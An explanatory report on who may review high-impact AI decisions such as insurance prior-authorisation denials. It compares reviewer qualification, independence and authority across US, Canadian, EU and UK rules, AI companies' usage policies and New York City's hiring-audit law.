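# Qualified human review of high-impact AI decisions: who may review, and what happens when nobody has authority

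## What review of an AI decision means

Human review of an AI decision means that a person examines what an AI system recommends or does, before or after it affects somebody. Review matters most for high-impact decisions, which have a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's rights, health, money or safety, such as refusing to pay for an operation or rejecting a loan or visa application. Legislatures, regulators, professional bodies and AI companies all demand human review of such decisions, but they use the term for activities as different as inspecting software before anyone uses it, having a doctor read one patient's file, and reconsidering a decision after the patient complains.

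A fictional health insurer receives 1,200 prior-authorisation requests a day (requests to approve cover for a treatment before the patient gets it). An AI tool reads each request and recommends approval or denial. The insurer is the tool's deployer because it uses the tool in its own work. The company that developed the tool is the provider.

The insurer is fictional, but its work is ordinary. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health-policy organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers file with the US government. It reports that private insurers covering people on the public Medicare programme decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 7.7% of them in whole or in part. At that rate the fictional insurer would deny about 92 requests a day. Denial rates ranged from 4.2% at Elevance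 Health to 12.8% at UnitedHealth Group, so anything between 50 and 154 denials a day would be realistic. The data do not show how often software contributed to these decisions. But in January 2026 the US government began a trial in six states of AI and similar technology for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare.

### System review, case review and appeal

System review is scrutiny of an AI system as a whole, before or during its use. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, launched a model in November 2023 that sorts work-permit applications. Before the launch, data scientists from another department, Global Affairs Canada, examined the design documents, the risk assessment and the plan for monitoring the model in use. The model uses fixed criteria to pick out routine files and automatically approves their eligibility. Officers still check whether the applicant is admissible to Canada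 and make every final decision. IRCC did not use AI to generate the criteria, but Canada's rules on automated decisions also cover plain rule-based systems.

The reviewers had no significant concerns, according to the summary in IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, but they warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when one's own judgement or the evidence points the other way. An officer who knows that the model has passed a file may check the rest of it less strictly. IRCC replied in writing that staff would reassess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week, and that the user manual would leave out the model's sorting rules. But an officer who does not know the rules will find it harder to notice when the model misapplies one. The verdict that the model was "highly accurate" rests on documents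 that IRCC itself supplied.

In case review, a person examines one AI recommendation before it takes effect. Suppose an insurer's tool recommends against a week of inpatient rehabilitation for a stroke patient. In California, a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical question must then consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Only such a professional may deny the request as medically unnecessary. The state enacted these rules in 2024 as Senate Bill 1120. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 1120* (2024), the software itself "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity.

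The affected person starts an appeal after the decision. In KFF's example, an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions, which counts as a partial denial, and the patient appeals by asking the insurer to reconsider the other four. In 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered. At these rates, the fictional insurer's 92 denials a day would lead to about 11 appeals and 9 reversals.

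These figures show that an organisation that relies on appeals to catch its errors leaves most of its denials unexamined. It doesn't follow that four in five of the remaining 81 denials were also wrong. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, and KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the right documents.

None of these reviews can replace another. A data scientist who inspects the whole system can find that it denies requests from one hospital twice as often as from another, but will not notice that it misread one patient's scan. The doctor with that patient's file can notice the misread scan but not the difference between hospitals. Appeals hardly ever expose a wrongful approval, because nobody has a reason to complain.

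Governments have drawn the same conclusion for their own agencies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive even where an officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot skip system review by putting a human at the end. The directive also calls for all three reviews. According to the Treasury Board Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the requirements for expert review and human involvement in decisions increase with the system's impact, while a way to challenge the decision is compulsory at every level. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum to federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), takes a similar approach. An AI use can count as high-impact with or without human oversight, and agencies must assess high-impact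 uses before launch, keep people in a position to intervene, and offer a human review and an appeal "when appropriate".

### Qualification, independence and authority

Whether any of these reviews can change an outcome depends on the reviewer, and people often confuse three properties a reviewer may have. Qualification is the competence to judge the output, plus any licence the law requires for the activity. Independence means that the reviewer did not build the system and does not gain from the result, though they may still work inside the organisation. Authority is the power to make, change or refuse the decision, granted by law or by a valid delegation.

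American bank regulators ask for something close to all three. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, states that the people who challenge a bank's statistical models should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". Influence is looser than authority, because a respected adviser can have influence but be unable to stop a letter from going out.

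Canada's expert reviewers of automated decision systems have two of the properties, qualification and reasonable independence, but lack the third, authority. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments that commission a review should choose people with specialised knowledge and normally at least five years of relevant work behind them. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including any earlier part in the system's design, and the department must not engage anyone whose conflict it cannot mitigate. But reviewers only advise. The department may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons, and a senior official, the Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the programme, considers the report and the department's reply before launch. Reviewers cannot block a system even if they report a "major issue", the category for problems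 that often require substantial changes before launch. Their leverage is publicity, because the department must publish the report or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

Advisory review is a defensible way to review a system, as long as somebody with authority has to read the advice. The Office of Management and Budget has an independent reviewer inside the agency comment on the impact assessment and a different person sign to accept the risk. The same arrangement fails in case review. If an insurer pays a university cardiologist to write an opinion on each of its heart-related denials, but a claims manager decides which letters to send, the manager can ignore the opinions. This is true even though the cardiologist knows the medicine and, if the fee does not depend on the answer, has no stake in it.

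Reviewers can also lack independence or expertise. A medical director whose bonus rises when the insurer spends less has the licence and the power to decide but is not independent. A compliance officer may have no link to the claims budget and the power to stop any letter, but cannot tell whether a denial is medically sound. The cardiologist needs a written delegation of authority, the medical director needs a different pay arrangement, and the compliance officer needs a clinician to make the medical judgement. More training, the usual remedy when a review goes wrong, would not help the cardiologist or the medical director.

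Rule-makers do not always require all three properties. Under California's clause on who may deny a request, the reviewer must be licensed and competent but need not be independent. An insurer can therefore satisfy the clause with a reviewer whom a patient would have good reason to distrust.

### Where the duty to review comes from

Duties to review come from statutes, regulators' guidance, professional licensing rules and AI companies' contract terms. They differ in whom they apply to and in the consequences of ignoring them.

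A statute binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it. In California, the head of the state regulator can penalise a health plan for each failure to meet the requirements that SB 1120 amended, and the regulator can inspect the AI tool. A wilful violation of the act that governs health plans is a crime, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The licensed clinician's role is older than the clause on AI, since California Assembly staff listed that role under existing law when they analysed the bill. An insurer therefore gains little by arguing that its tool is too new for the rules.

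Regulators' guidance is harder to classify because its force varies widely. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies state that their guidance on models sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that carried the guidance to national banks, confirms that departing from it will not in itself draw supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk, so a bank that ignores the guidance and then loses money through a bad model could face action. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

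The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum is also guidance, but it binds federal agencies. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that falls short of the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement in writing. The agency owes this duty only to the White House. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person who loses a benefit cannot rely on it alone to demand a review.

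Professional licensing rules bind a person rather than a company. The medical board can discipline a doctor who signs denials without reading them, or in serious cases take away her licence, whatever her employer told her to do. California's SB 1120 is tied to this system. A health plan must have a medical director with an unrestricted state licence or, if it is a specialised plan, a clinical director with a suitable one. When the plan denies a request, its letter to the treating doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Licensing rules do not reach the engineers who built the tool or the executives who bought it, unless they hold a licence.

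The newest source is the contract between an AI company and its customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who uses its Claude models, and it lists prior-authorisation decisions among the uses that need a qualified person with the authority to change the output. Where the law permits, Anthropic exempts approvals that are wholly favourable to the patient. If the fictional insurer used Claude, these terms would let about 1,108 approvals a day go out without a reviewer but require review of the 92 denials. The patient approved for 10 of 14 therapy sessions belongs with the 92, because a partial approval is not wholly favourable. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit automating high-stakes actions in insurance and medicine without human review. They contain no general exemption for approvals, though OpenAI can grant exceptions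 to particular partners.

A customer who breaks these terms risks a warning, restricted use or loss of the service. That can hurt a company that has built its work around one model, but the insurer's patients are not parties to the contract, and if the insurer switches to another company's model, the old terms don't cover its use. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also use such clauses to shift liability to their users. The clauses can still improve practice, but they do not commit the provider to checking anything.

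Rules from several sources usually apply at once. If the insurer sells health plans in California and its tool runs on Claude, the insurer answers to the state regulator and Anthropic, and its doctors answer to their licensing board. Anthropic tells customers to follow local law where it conflicts with or adds to Anthropic's requirements.

The insurer needs to know who may turn the tool's recommendation into a denial, what licence they need and how independent they must be of the insurer's budget. It also needs to know what happens to a request when no authorised person acts on it. Suppose the tool recommends against a cancer drug late on a Friday, after the only clinician on the insurer's list who is competent to judge the case has gone home. Neither the software nor the clerk on duty may deny the request. Unless the insurer has chosen a default outcome for such cases in advance, the request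 waits until Monday and the patient goes without the drug in the meantime.

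## When review is required, and when it must be external

Whether the insurer's prior-authorisation tool needs review depends on the rule. Some rules apply only to certain users, such as government agencies. Others apply based on the kind of decision, or on how much the software's output counts in making it. The same tool can be high-risk under one rule and outside the scope of another, often for reasons that have little to do with how much harm it could do.

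### Governments' own systems

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum to US agencies covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, and AI that others run on their behalf. A use is high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Officials must presume that AI is high-impact in fifteen kinds of use, including diagnosing patients, deciding on federal loans and assessing the risk posed by visa applicants. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

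The memorandum lists fifteen categories of AI use that are presumed to be high-impact. One covers the allocation of care in public insurance and the control of health-insurance costs, which describes a prior-authorisation tool well. But the memorandum does not apply to the insurer, a private company that runs its own plans. If a contractor ran identical software for the government's trial of AI prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, officials would have to presume that it was high-impact. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them, but a trial in six states would be hard to call small.

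Canada's rules also apply only to government, but they cover more systems within it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system, tool or statistical model that federal institutions use for an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The output need not be a principal basis for the decision. The American memorandum excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably would not require review of the Canadian model that sorts work-permit applications by fixed criteria.

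The amount of review a Canadian system needs depends on its score on the Treasury Board Secretariat's questionnaire. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their points, the department deducts 15% from the risk score. A final score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% at Level II (moderate), up to 75% at Level III (high) and anything above that at Level IV (very high).

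Under the directive's 2023 text, the deduction for good answers about safeguards could remove the need for a human decision-maker. Under that text, a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. If 169 points is 100%, a system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If it also has 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records amendments in June 2025, so a department should check the current table.

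A department that doesn't know the answer to a question on the questionnaire must choose the option with the lowest score. That is cautious for a question about safeguards, but for a question about risk, not knowing the answer lowers the system's level. An expert reviewer ought to catch this, because the reviewer's first task is to check the department's answers. But expert review starts at Level II, so a system that wrongly scores Level I never gets a reviewer.

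### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies too, and it classifies systems by their purpose. The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that must undergo third-party assessment under existing EU law, or its purpose can appear in Annex III, a list that includes employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing.

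In May 2026 the European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The final version is expected at the end of 2026, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Suppose the insurer opens a German subsidiary that uses the same tool. Annex III covers AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) excludes claims management. Software that checks whether a claim is valid under the policy, or how much to pay, is not high-risk on this ground, even though it may affect what the customer gets. A prior-authorisation tool does much the same before treatment,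 so the subsidiary could probably argue that its tool is excluded too. That argument isn't safe, because the draft defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide, among other things, whether to deny or deliver insurance services, and a tool that weighed a patient's expected future costs would come close to that.

The result would differ for a public insurer, because Annex III separately covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. One of the Commission's examples is a system that assesses which applications for healthcare need an in-depth examination by an outside body. That system is high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to forward the file. Germany's statutory health funds are public-law bodies, so a fund would probably have to treat the tool as high-risk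 while a private insurer would not. Misreading a patient's scan would cause the same harm in both cases. The Commission could close this gap through a delegated act adding claims decisions to Annex III, but not through guidelines, which can only interpret the list.

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome. The exception covers narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already finished, the detection of patterns in earlier decisions, and preparatory tasks. It never covers a system that profiles people. In the Commission's examples, a system that summarises medical reports qualifies if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A chatbot that answers the handler's factual questions, such as how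 old the applicant is, also qualifies, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility does not. The Commission also denies the exception to a system that flags applications as possibly fraudulent, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an output that makes a specific recommendation plays a "decisive role" and does not qualify for the exception. A statutory fund therefore could not use the exception for a tool that recommends approval or denial. It might be able to if the provider limited the tool to summaries, though the provider would still have to register the system in an EU database. The fund's handlers would also have to read the reports themselves, because the exception has no basis if they read only the summaries.

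Providers classify their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. A deployer can take on the provider's duties if it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, which matters to any insurer that builds a pricing tool on a general chatbot model.

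Some insurers may argue that their pricing models are not AI. The pricing blog Burning Cost's *EU AI Act insurance pricing* (2026) suggests that a statistical model whose structure people fixed in advance may fall outside the Act's definition. An insurer would be unwise to rely on that argument alone. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a summary for Europe's actuaries, Hadjistyllis expects the Commission's guidelines to settle whether life and health pricing models are covered.

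None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private insurer that installs a pricing model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may never have to comply. According to the Commission's draft, public authorities must bring even existing systems into line by August 2030, though Mayer Brown finds it unclear whether the Omnibus affects that deadline.

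### Data protection law

Data protection law applies to individual decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. If the decision uses health data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

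In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that treating scoring as mere preparation would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would have taken no decision and the bank could not explain the score.

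The insurer's German subsidiary is at risk under the same reasoning. If its clinicians confirm nearly every denial the tool recommends, a patient can argue that the recommendation was in effect the decision, regardless of who signed the letter. The court did not say how often the clinicians would have to disagree with the tool. Approvals are easier to automate because section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows insurers to make automated decisions that grant the customer's request.

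Britain loosened its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. These safeguards apply when an organisation takes a "significant decision", one with a legal or similarly significant effect, without meaningful human involvement. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* lists access to credit, employment, housing and public services among the examples. The organisation must inform the person, let them comment, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A British company that automates such a decision must therefore offer something close to an appeal, while California's SB 1120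 requires review by a clinician before a denial.

A British subsidiary of the insurer would gain little from the change. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says stricter rules apply to special category data, which includes health data. Software could not refuse an operation on its own unless the patient had explicitly consented, or unless a contract or law called for the decision and a substantial public interest justified it. The regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), explains how to tell whether a decision is in scope, but the consultation on it closed only on 29 May 2026.

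### Anthropic's list

Anthropic defines its high-risk areas by subject, and its policy applies to both public and private customers. The eleven areas are legal advice, medicine, investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal disputes or immigration status. The insurance entry includes claims and prior authorisation as well as pricing, so if the insurer's tool runs on Claude, the contract covers the decisions that the Commission's draft appears to leave out. Anthropic doesn't allow customers to use Claude for criminal justice decisions, even with a reviewer.

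Anthropic's terms don't require review when the model gives general information, explains a decision that a qualified person has already made, or applies a fixed rule without exercising judgement about the individual. They also exempt internal summaries that are not themselves the recommendation. This exemption is looser than the Commission's example, because it doesn't require the doctor to go back to the original reports. If a summary left out an important scan, it could lead to a denial without any breach of the terms.

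The exemption for wholly favourable decisions covers only approving care that a clinician has ordered, paying insurance claims, granting eligibility for health services and granting public benefits. Loan approvals still need review, which makes sense because a loan that the borrower cannot repay does harm. The exemption removes only the human review, so the insurer should still expect to tell patients that it used AI.

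The table compares the private insurer's tool with the same tool in a public scheme.

| Rule | Private insurer's tool | Same tool in a public scheme |
|---|---|---|
| US federal memorandum | Outside | Presumed high-impact if a federal agency uses it |
| Canada's directive | Outside | Covered in a federal programme, at a level that depends on the score |
| EU AI Act | Probably outside, as claims management | High-risk, but the duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest |
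| GDPR Article 22 | Covered if clinicians merely follow the tool | The same, though a statute may authorise automation |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Covered if nobody is meaningfully involved, with stricter rules for health data | The same |
| Anthropic's policy | Denials and partial approvals need review if the tool runs on Claude | The same, unless Anthropic has agreed other terms with the government |

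The rules in the public column are stricter mainly because a government can instruct its own agencies without passing a law, and because people who depend on a public benefit cannot switch to another provider. The second reason is limited, because a patient who already has cancer can seldom change private insurers in time either.

### State law and federal pre-emption

In the United States, state laws such as SB 1120 fill part of this gap, unless federal law overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early October 2026 Congress does not appear to have passed a general law pre-empting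 state AI laws. An insurer that stopped its clinical reviews in California because it expected pre-emption would be breaking the law now.

A new federal statute might not override state insurance laws, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally protects state laws regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. Existing federal pre-emption is a more immediate problem for some patients. Federal standards for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within Medicare, displace most state rules apart from those on licensing and solvency, so members of those plans probably cannot rely on California's SB 1120.

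### Internal, external and accredited reviewers

A rule that requires system review also determines how independent of the project the reviewer must be. The American memorandum requires the least independence, because its in-house reviewer need only have had no part in developing the system. That reviewer could still report to the manager who wants the tool. The chief AI officer, who sets up the review process, is also responsible for promoting the agency's AI goals.

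Canada goes further, requiring at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two independent reports at Level IV. Departments may choose experts from other government bodies, university staff, researchers from civil society groups, outside contractors or an advisory board. The government advises them to choose people from outside their own staff but does not require it. Riskier systems also need more senior approval. In the 2023 text of the directive, the department's most senior official must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. The experts only advise, but at Level IV a body outside the department can refuse to let the system operate.

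In the EU, most providers of Annex III systems may assess their own systems. As Burning Cost explains, this applies to points 2 to 8 of the list, which include credit scoring and health-insurance pricing. The provider checks its quality management, design process and technical documents against the Act, then declares that the system conforms. Providers of biometric systems, in point 1, may do this only if they have fully applied recognised technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to certify products. Officials delayed the high-risk rules partly because those standards were not ready, so some biometric providers may have to use a notified body. AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, goes through the outside assessment that product law already requires.

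Whether the EU requires external review of an AI system depends more on the history of product safety law than on how much harm the system could do. A company whose software scores the credit of millions of people can certify itself, while the maker of a lift with an AI safety component may need an outside body to certify it.

The argument for an outside reviewer is strongest where an organisation profits from errors in one direction. An insurer saves money when it wrongly denies a claim, and few patients appeal. An employee who reports that an AI tool denies too many claims is asking her own employer to spend more. An organisation may also need an outside reviewer because it lacks the expertise. A regional insurer, for example, may have excellent doctors but nobody who can test whether a model performs worse for one group of patients.

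The main arguments against external review are cost, delay and confidentiality. The Canadian guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review, and reviewers need security clearance and a written agreement before they begin. They have to see the system late enough to judge what the department will launch, but early enough for developers to fix it. They may also need access to personal data and a provider's trade secrets. Departments can publish a summary instead of the full report on grounds of security, intellectual property or privacy, which weakens the publicity that an advisory reviewer depends on.

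An outsider is not automatically independent either. The Canadian guide lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest and warns against departments reviewing each other's work. A consultancy that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The insurer can reduce the problem by fixing the fee and the right to publish before the work starts, and by having the consultancy report to the board rather than the claims department.

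On those terms, an outside review of the whole tool before launch and after each major change is worth paying for, even where no rule requires it. Outside review of every denial is much harder to justify. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing the insurer's 92 daily denials would take about 31 hours of specialist time a day, or roughly four full-time doctors in addition to its own clinicians. Reviewing a random sample of ten denials a week would take under three and a half hours. If one denial in five were wrong and the reviewers could recognise the errors, they would find at least one in about nine weeks out of ten.

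## Who counts as a qualified reviewer

The insurer needs a clinician responsible for each denial, somebody to test the whole tool, and an outsider to recheck a weekly sample. Most rules that ask for a "qualified" or "independent" reviewer are less help in choosing these people than they seem, because they define only one or two of the properties that matter. The same candidate can therefore satisfy one rule and fail another.

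### How the definitions compare

Anthropic published the most detailed definition for case review on 8 October 2026, and it takes effect on 12 November, according to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). A qualified person must have "the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. That person must meaningfully review the recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out as a decision.

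Earlier versions of Anthropic's usage policy used a looser phrase and did not define it. The June 2024 version required review by "a qualified professional in that field". Another archived version applied the requirement only to businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirement to output that reaches consumers, excluding dealings between businesses, from 15 September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks the company's terms, shows that the wording before the latest change still included "qualified professional".

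The change from "professional" to "person" allows more people to review decisions. A claims examiner with twenty years' experience of storm damage but no professional title can now review a home-insurance claim, unless the law requires a licence for that work. The new wording also requires reviewers to have authority, so an insurer can no longer have its denials reviewed by a doctor who has no power to change them, as it could under the 2024 wording.

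Anthropic also changed who is responsible for mistakes. In 2024 the customer's business was responsible for the accuracy of the information. Under the new policy, the qualified person "remains responsible" for what the customer delivers or decides. The insurer agreed to these terms, so the reviewer may never have seen them. A clause in somebody else's contract is unlikely by itself to make a doctor liable to a patient, but a doctor who takes on the role should ask for a copy and find out whether the insurer will defend her if a patient sues.

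The definition does not require independence. Anthropic would accept a medical director whose bonus depends on denying care, provided she knows the field, holds the licence and can change the output.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*, paragraph 2). The article defines none of these terms, and paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Anthropic's definition accepts either training or experience, but Article 26 requires both competence and training, so a cardiologist with thirty years' practice could fall short if nobody had taught her how the tool works.

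The article also leaves open what the person must be competent in. Article 14 of the Act, which covers the design of human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard it where necessary and stop the system. Recital 91, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links competence to AI literacy. It would be a weak reading to treat an administrator who has taken a course on the software as competent to oversee denials of heart surgery, because an overseer who cannot judge a scan has no basis for disregarding the tool's output. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a public health fund would be safer requiring both medical knowledge and knowledge of the system, from one person or from two who work together.

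Canada's definition covers people who review AI systems. The Government of Canada's guide to peer review, published on 6 January 2025, gives examples of the five years' work that qualifies an expert, such as testing models for bias, building automated decision systems or studying how a policy affects different groups. A department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. Reviewers need expertise in a technical field, such as statistics or computer science, and in an ethical one, such as privacy or public policy. Few people have both, which is one reason the government strongly recommends several reviewers even where its rules require only one.

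Neither list of fields includes the subject of the decision. The guide allows "other relevant areas", but a department could have a health-benefits system reviewed by a statistician and a privacy lawyer, neither of whom could recognise a wrong diagnosis. Reviewers check the department's documents and do not have to reproduce the system's results. The Government of Canada requires them to disclose any use of generative AI in the review.

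The government takes more care over reviewers' independence than Anthropic or the EU does. An expert from the public service should not work in a closely affiliated business line. Where possible, any fee should go to the reviewer's institution rather than to the reviewer. If a conflict of interest emerges during the review and cannot be mitigated, the reviewer should withdraw and the department should end the agreement.

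### Organisations that audit systems

When the EU requires a notified body, the rules apply to the organisation as well as its staff. Under Article 31 of the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else in the supply chain with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI, or sell consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The body must always have enough staff who know AI and data, and it must be competent to judge any work it subcontracts.

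The provider usually chooses the notified body and pays it. The Act makes it harder for providers to apply to several bodies and keep the most lenient verdict. Providers must declare that they have not lodged the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. Even with these safeguards, notified bodies still have an interest in keeping their clients happy.

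Companies outside the reach of notified bodies may still seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds AI-specific requirements, including some on auditors' competence, to a general standard that forbids certification bodies to advise clients on the management systems they certify. The insurer could earn a certificate by showing that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects faults. The certificate would not show that the insurer's tool reads scans correctly, so it is a poor substitute for testing the tool.

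The version of California's AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires. It would also let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Enrolment would make auditors traceable but would not test their skill. Legislators often change bills between the two houses, so an auditor needs to check the final text before assuming that any of these duties apply.

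### New York City's hiring audits

The best evidence of what happens when a law requires an independent auditor comes from New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021. The law covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applicants. An employer that uses one must commission a bias audit every year, publish the results on its website and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. It postponed enforcement from 15 April to 5 July 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023). Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

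The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and reports an impact ratio of 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit does not cover age or disability.

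New York City changed its definition of an independent auditor between the first draft of its rule and the final version. According to JD Supra's *New York City Updates Proposed Rules*, the first draft required only someone "not involved in using or developing" the tool, so an employer's own legal department might have qualified. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines an independent auditor as a person or group "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* lists the ties that disqualify an auditor, including past or present involvement in using, developing or distributing the tool, and employment by, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

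The definition contains no test of competence and does not mention statistics, employment law or years of experience. New York therefore regulates independence, whereas Anthropic defines competence and ignores independence. Competence matters because the auditor has a lot to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out data, such as a particular period, as long as the report discloses the choice.

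An employer may even rely on an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Notice of Adoption for NYC Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that several employers can share one audit of the same tool if each has supplied its own data or has never used the tool. This is reasonable in an employer's first year with a tool, when it has no data of its own. But a tool that treats a bank's applicants evenly may not treat a hospital's applicants evenly.

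Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits made under the law and built software to automate the work. They found problems with the data, the groups covered and the metrics. They run an auditing company and would gain from more demanding audits, but anyone can check the problems they report against the rules.

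The main evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). Acting as job seekers, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

The 95% of employers with no report did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human discretion. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that believes its recruiters give the score less weight needs no audit and does not have to explain this to anyone. From outside, a missing report looks the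 same whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8, which looks better than one would expect of hiring tools in general. The tools may be fair, but employers with poor results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them. The study cannot separate these explanations.

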